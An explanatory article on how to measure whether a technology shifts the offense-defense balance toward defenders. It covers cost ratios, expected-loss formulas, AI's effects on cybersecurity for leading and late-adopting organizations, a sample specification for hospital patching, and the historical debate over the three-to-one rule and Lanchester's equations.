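# Measuring whether a technology shifts advantage toward defenders

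## What it means for a technology to favor defenders

The offense-defense balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to defend. People usually express it as the amount an attacker would have to spend to win, divided by the amount the defender has spent. The idea comes from the study of war between states, and writers on computer security, biological weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted it. People in these fields often claim that a technology, such as an interceptor missile, a vaccine, or a program that looks for software flaws, favors the defense. Nobody can check such a claim until its author names the quantity that the technology changes, and there are several candidates.

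### The idea in the study of war

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic definition in 1978: the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and the defense has the advantage when the reverse is true. Jervis cared about this because of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe. If defense is easier, a state can make itself much safer while alarming its neighbors only a little, but if offense is easier, every state has reason to arm heavily and strike early.

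Jervis put two questions under one heading. One is about money: does a state have to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack? The other is about timing: given the forces that already exist, is it better to strike first or to wait? Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued that the advantage of striking first deserves a name of its own, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, accept the separation. That leaves the money question, which Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 definition answers. The balance is the cost of the forces that an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces that the defender has deployed. If the defender has deployed $1 million worth and the attacker needs $3 million worth, the balance is 3 to 1, and a higher number means a harder attack.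 (Garfinkel and Dafoe turn the fraction upside down, so in their work a higher number means an easier attack. Anyone comparing figures from two papers should check which way up they are.)

The words "has deployed" in Glaser and Kaufmann's definition tie the ratio to the defender's present level of spending, so the ratio can differ at other levels. An earlier definition, by Sean Lynn-Jones, referred only to the investment ratio that victory requires. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this implies the same ratio at every level of spending, so if $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million just beats $2 million.

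*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), on the security of organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, keeps the land-warfare definition of the balance as the comparative investment each side needs for victory. But victory is harder to identify against a hospital's computer network than against an army, because it could mean several different things. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors.

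Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists other things people have meant by the phrase, including the damage attackers do, the leverage they gain over a rival, and the inconvenience of having to remember many passwords. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. Costs are also hard to pin down. Lohn cites his earlier work, in which estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by six orders of magnitude. When one side of the cost ratio is that uncertain, claiming that the balance in cyberspace is 2 to 1 or 1 to 2 means little.

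### Level and shift

We can judge a technology by how far it shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, even if we don't know which side is ahead now.

A technology can help defenders even if attackers keep the advantage. Suppose an attacker needs to spend only 20 cents to overcome each dollar of defense, and a new security product raises this to 40 cents. The product has doubled the cost of an attack, but a comparison of only which side is ahead would show no change. A technology can also help attackers while defenders stay well ahead, for example by cutting the attacker's cost from $5 per dollar of defense to $4.

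Lohn bases his method on this separation. Scholars have argued for decades over whether cyberspace favors offense, and he does not try to settle the question because the aim is to push the balance toward defense whichever side is ahead. Instead, he collects nine arguments that offense has the advantage and nine that defense does, and asks how AI would strengthen or weaken each one. He reaches no single answer, since AI helps the defense in some respects, hurts it in others, and makes no difference in still others.

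Shift seems to be the right basis for judging technologies, though the level of advantage still matters for deciding which contests most need help. A single sentence can contain both kinds of claim. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites one study suggesting that offense is currently favored in biosecurity and that AI may tilt the balance further. The first claim is about level and the second is about shift. They need separate evidence, since attackers could have the upper hand in biology today without AI increasing their advantage.

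Shifts are also hard to see, even after a war has tested the technology. Early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that new anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of the defense. The price difference looked overwhelming, since a missile cost around $20,000 and a tank half a million. When Jervis reviewed the question five years later, closer study had cast doubt on that conclusion, and he declined to give a verdict. Comparing prices leaves out how often the missiles hit and how tank crews respond once they know about them.

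### From spending to success

What the price tags lack is a link between money and results. Economists who study conflict supply one with a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's chance of success from what each side invests. In its simplest form the chance equals the attacker's share of all the money spent:

p = A / (A + D)

Here A is the attacker's spending, D is the defender's, and p is the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker spends $1 million and the defender $4 million, p is 1/5, or 20 percent.

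Now suppose a technology makes each dollar the defender spends twice as effective. The formula becomes A / (A + 2D), and with the same budgets the attacker's chance of success falls from 20 percent to 1/9, or about 11 percent. To keep a 20 percent chance, the attacker would have to spend $2 million instead of $1 million. The same shift can therefore be measured as a change in the attacker's success rate or in the attacker's cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a metric for each. The first is how well the attacker does at a given ratio of spending, and the second is the ratio of spending the attacker needs for a given degree of success.

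The formula is used for convenience and is not based on measurements. It treats success as all or nothing, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe's more general version also allows partial success, measured, for example, by the area of territory captured. It also implies that doubling both sides' budgets changes nothing, which is not true in their models of invasions and cyberattacks.

### Expected loss

A contest success function describes a single attack, but most defenders face many, and the number can change. If a bank halves the success rate of fraud but then faces three times as many attempts, it suffers 50% more successful frauds than before.

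The standard remedy is to multiply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from a type of attack as

expected loss = N × p × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a success does. They use it to estimate how much harm an AI model would add, so they take the harm with AI and subtract the harm without it. Reverse the subtraction and the result is what defenders gain:

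differential defensive benefit = (N₀ × p₀ × h₀) − (N₁ × p₁ × h₁)

The zeros mark the baseline, what would have happened without the technology, and the ones mark the world in which attackers and defenders can both use it. The benefit is "differential" because the second bracket already includes whatever attackers do with the technology, so the benefit can be negative.

A technology's differential defensive benefit can be negative even when the technology works. Suppose a group of companies faces 1,000 attempted intrusions a year, of which 5 percent succeed, at a cost of $100,000 each. The expected loss from those 50 successful intrusions is $5 million. Then a new tool becomes available to everyone. Defenders use it to close some of their weak points, and the success rate drops to 4 percent. Attackers use it to prepare intrusions with less labor, and attempts rise to 1,500. The expected loss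 from the resulting 60 successful intrusions is $6 million, so the differential defensive benefit is minus $1 million.

A vendor could truthfully say that the tool cuts the success rate of attacks by a fifth. If attempts had stayed at 1,000, losses would have fallen to $4 million. Above the break-even point of 1,250 attempts, the extra volume outweighs the better defense.

Additional attempts can come from existing attackers or new ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), treats attempts as a matter of scale and the number of actors as a matter of incentives. In the example, the rise from 1,000 to 1,500 attempts might mean that 200 criminal groups went from 5 attempts each to 7.5, or that 100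 new groups joined them at the old rate. The loss is the same either way, but the response would probably differ depending on whether the tool made existing criminals more productive or drew in people who previously stayed out.

Harm needs the same care, since h has to mean the same thing in both brackets. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber calculation on an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The figures differ partly because of underreporting and partly because the larger one includes what victims and everyone else spend on security. Buying a defensive tool therefore adds to the measured harm in the larger figure but not to reported losses.

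For some dangers the average loss is also the wrong thing to watch, because one success would be a catastrophe. What matters then is the chance that at least one attempt gets through. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a formula for a defense made of layers, all of which an attacker must pass. If each of n layers fails with probability q, and attackers make N attempts, the chance is

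L = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᴺ

Take ten layers, each of which fails half the time. Against 100 attempts, the chance of at least one breach is about 9 percent. Against 1,000 attempts it is about 62 percent. An eleventh layer brings this down to 39 percent, and getting back below the original 9 percent takes four extra layers in all. So volume can defeat a defense that has not weakened in the slightest, although by the same arithmetic a handful of good layers can absorb a tenfold increase. (The formula assumes that layers fail independently. It overstates the protection if one stolen password opens several of them.)

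### How cost, time and success rates enter

Assessors can rarely observe the whole product. They measure pieces of it, and the pieces fall into three families.

Measures of cost relate to both the number of attempts, N, and the probability that each succeeds, p. If an attack becomes more expensive, some attackers give up, which lowers N, and those who continue on the same budget succeed less often, which lowers p. Measures of time relate to p and to the harm from each success. A company that repairs a known flaw within a day gives attackers less opportunity to use it, and one that notices an intruder on the second day rather than the fortieth loses fewer files. Suppose the tool in the example above also speeds up detection, reducing the harm of each success from $100,000 to $80,000 while N and p stay as they were in that example. The expected loss falls to $4.8 million, so the technology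 yields a benefit of $200,000 a year instead of doing $1 million in damage.

The success rate, p, is only one factor, but it is the one people most easily mistake for the whole. Published figures often cover only part of p. An intruder usually has to complete several steps, and Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps together, so halving any one of them halves the total. When the intruder has a choice of routes, halving the probability of one route reduces the total by less than half. Suppose an intruder gets in by deceptive email with probability 30 percent and through a software flaw with probability 20 percent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent. A tool that halves the second probability lowers the total only to 37 percent, a reduction of about a sixth, even though it could accurately be described as halving successful exploitation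 of software flaws.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the use of AI for both offense and defense. AI for offense raises the rate at which attackers arrive, including those drawn in by existing attackers. AI for defense raises the rates at which defenders find and patch flaws. The model gives the expected cumulative number of exploits, which can be compared with a reference case in which neither side has AI. The comparison is close to a differential defensive benefit, but it counts exploits, so the harm of each one has to be estimated separately.

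### Why the question arose for AI

Several funders and governments now want to speed up defensive technologies to help societies cope with what AI makes possible, so they need a way to tell which technologies qualify. Bengio and colleagues report that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants totaling up to £4 million for projects that protect societal systems. They also find little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related risks, and they leave policymakers, investors and researchers to judge whether a given defensive development improves security overall or shifts the advantage toward attackers.

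It is rarely obvious whether a technology favors defenders. Software that finds vulnerabilities, for example, can help both sides. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps security researchers look for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one. Attackers can use the same type of tool to find flaws and break in before anyone has patched them. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next such tool has to estimate both effects for the people who will actually be defending and attacking.

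## Specifying the attacker, the defender and the baseline

Whether a technology favors defenders can depend on which attackers and defenders the assessor compares. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended the same computers under the same conditions. When the defending agents had to keep services running while they blocked intruders, the difference between the two sides was not statistically significant, which the paper interprets as near-parity. To isolate the difficulty of each role, the experiment deliberately excluded delays such as a hospital taking months to install a software patch. Managers of such a hospital therefore can't use the result to judge whether AI will help them.

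### What to settle first

The attacker's aim determines what counts as success. A ransomware group, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, mostly doesn't care whom it hits. An intelligence agency wants particular information and may hide in a network for years to get it. Jason Healey of Columbia University argues in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) that smash-and-grab attackers rely mainly on widespread software flaws, while intelligence agencies depend more on deception. A tool that repairs known flaws should therefore hurt ransomware groups more than intelligence agencies.

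Attackers also differ in what they can do with a new technology. In May 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast that only highly capable states would make full use of AI in advanced operations in the near term. It also judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027. By July 2026 Healey could cite a ransomware infection in which an AI drove the whole extortion. That case may not count as advanced, but it is a good reason to put a date on any assumption about what attackers can do.

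A one-year and a ten-year assessment of the same tool could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favor attackers in the near term, because they can easily use it to speed up the search for flaws, whereas defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without breaking anything. In the longer term, it says, defenders may gain a lasting advantage because they can see more of their own systems than an attacker can.

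Defenders may get the technology late, or lose access to it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), on export controls for advanced AI, points out that defensive gains go to those who can obtain, afford and operate the best systems, and that a country can lose its access. Healey cites a recent example in which the US government briefly shut down two models made by the AI company Anthropic. A hospital that had dismissed its patching team before such a shutdown might be worse off than one that had never bought the tool.

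Last year's losses are a poor baseline for judging a technology, because losses also change for other reasons. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the share of businesses reporting ransomware attacks fell from 3 percent to 1 percent in a year. A company that had sold an ineffective security product to a typical sample of those businesses could have claimed that ransomware fell by two-thirds among its customers. A comparison with similar businesses that didn't buy the product would have shown about the same decline.

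Losses can also be rising already. Suppose ransomware costs a group of hospitals $10 million a year, and attackers' use of AI will raise this to $16 million without automated patching or $12 million with it. Patching then saves $4 million compared with what would have happened without it, although a comparison with last year would make it appear to add $2 million to losses. The $4 million figure assumes that attackers would have used AI to the same effect without the patching tool. If the tool itself is the source of their gains, the baseline stays at $10 million and patching does add $2 million to losses.

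### One detection tool at five scales

Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, separates five scales of cyber conflict to reconcile writers who seem to disagree. A hypothetical program can illustrate what difference the scales make. It raises an alarm within an hour of an intruder entering a network, while older programs take ten days.

The narrowest scale is a single asset (one computer, network or piece of software) facing a threat. If an assessor stages 100 intrusions and a detection program catches 90 of them within an hour, the program clearly helps the defender at this scale.

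The next step is to specify a particular attacker and defender. Healey's example is not Russia and Ukraine but Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence group, and Prykarpattyaoblenergo, the Ukrainian electricity company whose control center it disrupted. A group like Sandworm could buy a copy of the program and rehearse its attack until nothing set off an alarm, while an ordinary criminal gang might not bother. An alarm at three in the morning also does little for a utility with nobody on shift. Depending on the pair, the 90 percent might stay the same or shrink to almost nothing.

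The operational scale covers the ongoing contest between adversaries inside networks, many of which belong to neither side. US Cyber Command acts at this scale when it tries to stop Russian operators. Both sides break in and watch for intruders, so both can use the program. Healey cites the view that the more persistent side has the advantage. The program might help whichever side already holds more of the disputed machines.

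At the strategic scale, an assessor looks at one state's campaigns against another and at both states' national aims. Ukraine could catch twice as many Russian intrusions and still gain little if Russia bombed its power stations instead.

The widest scale is the whole system, which includes every attacker and defender on the internet, even criminals and hobbyists. At this scale, the program's effect depends on how it spreads. If a few thousand rich companies buy it, criminals can attack everyone else instead, and total losses may barely change. If the maker of a common operating system includes it in a routine update, the program protects millions of machines at little cost for each. Healey recommends defenses that work at this scale because attacks already do. For example, a single intrusion into SolarWinds, a software supplier, directly affected 18,000 companies.

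Detection has improved across the system, though this is hard to interpret. Healey reports that nearly 70 percent of breaches in 2016 took months or longer to detect, and that by 2020 about the same share were discovered within days. He suspected that ransomware explained much of this change, since gangs must reveal themselves to demand payment. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, later cited a security firm's data in which detection times fell sharply even after allowing for ransomware, so at least part of the improvement seems real.

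Scale also affects what an assessor counts. Healey asks whether SolarWinds was one campaign, 110 active intrusions or 18,000 latent ones. The attackers' success rate is 100 percent if an assessor counts campaigns, but 0.6 percent if the assessor counts exposed companies, because they actively broke into only 110 of 18,000. Either count works, but the comparison is meaningless if the assessor uses one for the baseline and the other for the world with the technology.

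### Defenders who adopt late

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone object to treating every defender as if it were Google. They distinguish leading-edge organizations, which have strong security teams and adopt new defenses quickly, from trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, understaff security and install patches late. They argue that AI could leave trailing-edge organizations worse off, regardless of how it affects leading-edge ones.

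Murphy and Stone begin their argument with the fact that most badly defended organizations have escaped serious attack. They think this is because skilled criminals are scarce and their time is expensive, so many weak targets aren't worth attacking. If attacking a clinic costs $5,000 in labor and has a 10 percent chance of yielding $30,000, the expected return is only $3,000, so nobody attacks. If AI then cuts the labor cost to $2,000, the attack becomes profitable even though the clinic's defenses haven't changed. To make it unprofitable again, the clinic would have to reduce the chance of success to below 6.7 percent.

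AI also helps attackers turn a published repair into a working attack on anyone who hasn't installed it. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Well-funded organizations can also miss updates. Equifax, a large US credit agency with its own security staff, overlooked one old application when it patched a flaw in March 2017. Attackers got in that May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans.

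Murphy and Stone concede that when software makers use AI to repair their products, late adopters who use those products eventually benefit too. AI could also keep a list of an organization's machines and software, which might have revealed the application that Equifax forgot. They expect detection to give defenders a decisive advantage in the end. But each organization has to fit inventory and detection systems to its own peculiar equipment, and trailing-edge organizations are short of the money and staff to do that.

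Other experts expect much the same. The NCSC thought there was only a remote chance of universal access to defensive AI by 2027, and considered a "digital divide" between systems almost certain. Healey expects the near-term benefits to go mainly to the "security one percent", the few defenders with enough money and skill, and to those who can rely on the big AI companies and platforms for protection. These forecasts rest on similar reasoning, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Healey and Jain do cite data in which large firms have become less likely to suffer an incident since 2008 and small firms more likely, but most of that period came before capable AI.

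The UK government survey gives the argument less support. The share of businesses that identified a breach or attack stayed at 43 percent, while ransomware fell. Among the smallest businesses, the share requiring two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) rose from 35 to 43 percent, but among the next size up, the share carrying out security risk assessments fell from 48 to 41 percent. The survey covers only breaches that organizations noticed and were willing to report, and the interviews ended in December 2025, before the more capable models of 2026. Small firms are also not always late adopters, since a three-person firm whose software updates automatically may be better patched than Equifax was.

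The mechanism seems sound, but the predicted surge had not appeared in British businesses by late 2025. Assessors should still report late adopters separately, because a total can hide what happens to them. Suppose 10 large firms each lose $10 million a year to attacks and 990 small ones each lose $50,000. A technology that cuts the large firms' losses by 60 percent and doubles the small firms' losses has a differential defensive benefit of $10.5 million a year, even though it makes 99 percent of the defenders worse off.

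### Whether offense and defense can be told apart

Some critics would reject the idea however the attacker and defender are specified. An essay from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, argues that offense and defense in cyberspace are so hard to distinguish that the distinction is "entirely empty". It points to the US strategy of "defend forward", in which moves the military calls defensive can look like attacks. Tools and skills are also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center notes that one of the best ways to protect a system is penetration testing, in which defenders break into their own computers to look for weak points.

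An assessor can measure outcomes without sorting tools into offensive and defensive ones and counting them, a method that fails when both sides can use the same tool. The assessor only has to name an attacker, a defender and an outcome, such as the number of days a year on which ransomware keeps a hospital from using its records, and then test whether that number rises or falls when both sides have the penetration-testing program. If the police raid the ransomware gang's servers before it attacks, the raid counts as spending by the defending side. Rebecca Slayton's cost comparison for Stuxnet, the US-Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment, also specifies a particular attacker and defender. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) likewise treats the net advantage from AI cyber tools as measurable, and expects it to vary from tool to tool.

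The objection still partly holds where both parties attack. Healey finds attack and defense distinguishable when the target is a company, because most companies cannot strike back. They are hard to distinguish at the operational scale, where military and intelligence services do much the same things to each other. An assessment involving two rival states therefore needs two specifications, one with each state as the attacker, because a technology may favor the defender in one and the attacker in the other.

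The Cato essay also argues that people misperceive the balance and that it is hard to measure. Misperception matters less when counting hospital losses than when explaining why states go to war. But the balance is still hard to measure, even when the attacker and defender are specified.

### A specification for automated patching in hospitals

Suppose a health ministry is considering software that installs security repairs automatically. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that the constraints are now validating flaws, software maintainers' capacity and getting patches installed, rather than finding flaws. Delay is dangerous because attackers can start exploiting a flaw once the patch is public, while users are still updating, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains. According to Healey, organizations take an average of 243 days to patch. He also expects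 AI defenses to leave medical devices and old hospital hardware unprotected, so evaluators have to specify which machines the software reaches.

The ministry's assessor might write the following, with real figures in place of these invented ones.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Criminal ransomware groups that want payment, choose freely among victims and spend up to $50,000 on an attack. Exclude states and insiders. |
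| Defenders | 200 public hospitals, each with at most three security staff and no night shift. Report the 50 slowest patchers separately. |
| Scale | All such groups against all 200 hospitals. Record separately any attacks that move to clinics outside the 200. |
| Period | January 2027 to December 2028, with a result for each year. |
| Technology | Software that tests and installs vendors' patches on office computers and servers within 72 hours of release. It does not reach medical devices. |
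| Access | 100 hospitals, chosen by lot, get the software in January 2027 and the others in January 2029. Attackers can buy it from the first day. |
| Baseline | The same hospitals and years if nobody had the software, with all other AI tools available as usual. Estimate this from the 100 hospitals that wait, correcting for attacks that shift to them and for attackers' use of the software. |
| Attempt | One group's effort to enter one hospital's network, however many machines it touches. An attack through a shared supplier counts once for each hospital it reaches. |
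| Success | The group locks or steals patient records, or stops a clinical service for more than four hours. |
| Loss | Ransom, recovery costs, lost income and a fixed sum for each canceled treatment. Include outages that faulty patches cause. Report the price of the software separately. |
| Result | Baseline loss minus loss with the software, in dollars per year, with a 90 percent interval. |

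## Reading force ratios: the three-to-one rule and Lanchester's equations

Long before political scientists wrote about the offense-defense balance, soldiers had a rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to win. This three-to-one figure is a force ratio, the attacker's strength divided by the defender's. A technology that raises the required ratio from three to four has made attacks harder. But the required ratio also depends on how much of the front an assessor looks at, and the same ratio can imply either a large or a modest advantage for the defender.

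### Where the rule applies

Nobody knows who first stated the three-to-one rule, and the Dupuy Institute, a research group that grew out of the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy, knows of no original statement of it. Dupuy complained in 1979 that the rule didn't specify whether to count men, weapons or firepower. The US Army still included a version in its 2014 manual FM 6-0, claiming that defenders have historically had better than even odds against an attacker about three times as strong.

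The RAND study *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat* (Davis, 1995) gives a narrower version of the rule. Davis thinks it holds approximately when a mechanized force attacks an equally competent one head-on, and the defender fights from prepared positions in good defensive terrain. Strength here is a score based mostly on tanks and other major equipment. In other situations the defender's advantage is normally smaller.

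Davis applies the rule to a sector, the stretch of front that one corps holds (or one division, in rough country). Across a whole theater of war, the attacker needs much less than three to one because he can choose where to concentrate. Suppose a defender spreads 100,000 soldiers evenly over ten sectors. An attacker with 163,000 puts about 6,700 in each of eight sectors, to keep the defenders there occupied, and 55,000 in each of the other two. He outnumbers the defender 5.5 to 1 in those two sectors, although his overall advantage is only 1.6 to 1.

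In Davis's model, the break-even point for the theater is a ratio of about 1.6 attackers to each defender. At that ratio, the attackers lose about 1.6 soldiers for every defender lost, so both armies lose the same fraction of their soldiers. Other plausible assumptions give break-even ratios from 1.2 to 2.1. The ratio rises if the defender sees the attack coming and moves troops to the threatened sectors, or if the battle lasts long enough for reserves to arrive. In mobile warfare, where the defender has no prepared positions, it can fall to about 0.8, so an outnumbered army can break even by attacking.

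The difference mattered in the 1980s, when estimates of the Warsaw Pact's advantage over NATO in central Europe ranged from 1.5:1 to 2.2:1. Anyone who applied the three-to-one rule to the whole theater would have concluded that NATO was fairly safe, but the result was in doubt on Davis's figures.

### Lanchester's two laws

The rule provides a threshold, but no account of how numbers turn into losses. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed one in 1914, and the Russian scientist Osipov found the same equations independently. Let A be the number of attackers and D the number of defenders. If both sides can see what they are shooting at, their losses are

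dA/dt = −k_D × D

dD/dt = −k_A × A

Here k_D is the number of attackers one defender puts out of action per day, and k_A is the number of defenders one attacker puts out of action per day. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it, not on how many soldiers it has, because a gunner who can already see a target doesn't hit more targets when others stand nearby.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

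dA/dD = (k_D × D) / (k_A × A)

Multiplying out and integrating gives

k_A × A² − k_D × D² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness per soldier times the square of its numbers. If the attackers start with greater strength, they outlast the defenders. For example, if 2,000 attackers fight 1,000 equally effective defenders until no defenders are left, √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,730, attackers remain.

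The linear law is for unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling an area without knowing where the enemy is. A shell that lands at random hits more people if more people are there, so losses depend on the numbers on both sides:

dA/dt = −k_D × A × D

dD/dt = −k_A × A × D

Division now gives dA/dD = k_D/k_A, and the quantity that stays constant is k_A × A − k_D × D. Each side's fighting strength is therefore proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The same 2,000 attackers would beat the same 1,000 defenders and have 1,000 attackers left.

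### Nine times as effective, or three

Davis takes three to one to be the ratio at which both sides lose the same fraction of their strength per day. Under the square law, the attackers lose the fraction k_D × D/A and the defenders lose k_A × A/D. These are equal when

k_D/k_A = (A/D)² = 3² = 9

Under the linear law the fractions are k_D × D and k_A × A, which are equal when

k_D/k_A = A/D = 3

So the same rule makes each defender nine times as effective as an attacker under one law, and only three times under the other.

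Suppose 3,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders, and each day the attackers lose 90 soldiers and the defenders 30. Both sides lose 3 percent, and either law can reproduce those numbers. The laws' predictions differ if only 1,000 attackers come. Under the square law, the defenders would still hit 90 attackers a day and lose only 10 soldiers, a ratio of nine to one. Under the linear law, the defenders would also lose 10 but would hit only 30, because they are firing blindly at a third as many targets, and the ratio would be three to one. Observations made only when attackers outnumber defenders three to one can't show which law is right.

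If a new weapon doubles k_D, the break-even ratio rises from 3 to 6 under the linear law but only to about 4.2 under the square law. An assessor who saw the ratio rise to 4.2 and wrongly assumed the linear law would conclude that the weapon had raised k_D by 41 percent instead of 100 percent.

Real combat mixes aimed and unaimed fire, so the right exponent could lie between the linear law's 1 and the square law's 2. Davis reports that two of RAND's computer models of theater warfare used an exponent of about 1.6, which the modelers based on theoretical arguments and loose fits to historical data. With that exponent, break-even at three to one implies that defenders are nearly six times as effective as attackers.

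### The dispute of 1988 and 1989

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in a 1982 article that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in central Europe. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts the debate that followed in the journal *International Security*. The military analyst Joshua Epstein criticized Mearsheimer for relying on the three-to-one rule and cited Dupuy's battle data against it. Mearsheimer then questioned the data and Dupuy's conclusions. In the summer of 1989, Dupuy defended his research and accused Mearsheimer of errors, and the editors ended the exchange there. This account comes from Dupuy's side, but the data are open to inspection. Mearsheimer's article still draws criticism, and *Mearsheimer's Folly* (White, 2017) calls his statements about NATO's capability clearly wrong.

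Dupuy's organization compiled a database of battles from 1600 to 1973 for the US Army. The Dupuy Institute reports that when Army analysts grouped 598 of these battles by the ratio of attacking to defending troops, attackers with at least a three-to-one advantage won 74 percent of the time. In the groups with lower ratios, down to attackers outnumbered 1.5 to 1, attackers won between 58 and 63 percent of the time. Only 106 of the 598 attackers had an advantage of three to one or more.

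These results refute the rule as a general requirement. They are weaker evidence against the narrow version, which Davis believes is what Mearsheimer meant, because the database pools meeting engagements, surprise attacks and assaults on fortified lines. Its averages can't show what happens when equally good armies fight over prepared positions. Dupuy's own estimates are also consistent with the narrow version. The Dupuy Institute quotes him as saying that defense is between about 1.3 and more than 3 times as strong as offense, depending on terrain and preparation.

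The institute has since published results for a larger set of division-level engagements from 1904 to 1991, most of them from the Second World War.

| Attackers per defender | Attackers won | Engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 42% | 77 |
| 1.00 to 1.49 | 55% | 150 |
| 1.50 to 1.99 | 59% | 123 |
| 2.00 to 2.49 | 71% | 56 |
| 2.50 to 2.99 | 83% | 53 |
| 3.00 to 3.49 | 69% | 48 |
| 3.50 to 3.98 | 77% | 30 |
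| 4.06 to 5.87 | 65% | 66 |
| 6.06 to 7.90 | 88% | 17 |
| 8.20 to 17.87 | 100% | 22 |

Attackers began winning more than half their battles at about even numbers, and their success rate did not change markedly at three to one. The Dupuy Institute concludes that the Army manual's claim is wrong, which seems right if the manual is read literally. The 1984 database shows a similar pattern, but Dupuy's organizations built both databases, and they probably share many battles.

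But the success rate doesn't rise steadily with the force ratio. Attackers won less often at four or five to one than at two and a half to one. The institute attributes some of this to engagements in which a large force sent only a battalion forward to probe. After it removed 102 limited attacks, attackers won 73 percent of engagements at ratios from 4.06 to 5.87, still below the 83 percent at ratios from 2.50 to 2.99. Chance could account for part of the remaining gap, since each range contains only about fifty engagements.

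The American Civil War gives the three-to-one rule more support. The two armies had similar weapons and training, and many of their officers had attended the same academy, so differences in quality should matter less. Attackers with less than a two-to-one advantage won about 10 of 40 battles. They won half of the six fought at slightly over two to one, and all three fought at three to one or more. Three battles are too few to establish a threshold, but defenders in that war clearly had an advantage that doesn't show in the pooled figures.

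In France and Germany in 1944, by contrast, attacks at ratios between 1.15 and 1.88 failed only 21 percent of the time, and none of the 42 attacks at 2.71 or higher failed, according to a table in the Dupuy Institute's *The 3-to-1 Rule in Histories* (2017). The difference can't safely be attributed to eighty years of new weapons, because the institute counted the 1944 attackers as winners if they advanced, but recorded two First World War engagements, at Bazentin Ridge and the Dardanelles, as draws even though the attackers had advanced.

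### Testing the equations against casualties

Lanchester's equations describe losses, so win rates can't test them directly. As the force ratio rises, the number of attackers lost per defender lost should fall under the square law but stay the same under the linear law. The Dupuy Institute plotted force ratios against casualty ratios for 243 battles between 1600 and 1900 and 628 engagements between 1904 and 1991, and found little pattern.

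If three to one were the break-even point in RAND's sense, battles fought at that ratio should cluster around three attackers lost for every defender lost. Only one battle in the older set and one in the newer set came close. The institute also checked the battles against two rival rules from old US Army manuals, and neither matched. Under one rule, an attacker at three to one loses a third as many soldiers as the defender. Under the other, which is for armor, both sides lose the same number.

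The institute regards the results as evidence against Lanchester's square law, partly because the relation between numbers and losses looks much the same before and after 1900, whereas Lanchester had expected concentrated fire to matter more in modern war. That is a fair objection to his historical claim, but the plots are a weak test of his equations. The institute remarks that if any curve fits the points, it is a hyperbola, which is what the square law would produce if defenders had the same advantage in every battle. That advantage obviously varies, and differences in terrain and troop quality could hide either law. The casualty counts also include prisoners, and neither law describes the thousands of men a fleeing army may lose to capture after the shooting has stopped.

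According to the institute, numbers influence who wins, and winning or losing then influences casualties. This explanation seems more plausible than a direct link between the two ratios. It also fits Davis's point that in better computer simulations, a losing side can break off the battle instead of fighting until nobody is left.

The square law does better in artificial conditions. Davis describes simulations of individual tanks on flat, featureless ground, where the chance of a hit depended on range. In simple cases where the two sides approached head-on, the square law could reasonably approximate the results. Davis considers the equations with constant coefficients a poor description of most real combat, but still useful for explaining simple points such as the value of concentration. An assessor can therefore use them to work out the implications of a claimed improvement, but shouldn't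 use them to infer a weapon's effectiveness from a historical force ratio.

### How armies use what they have

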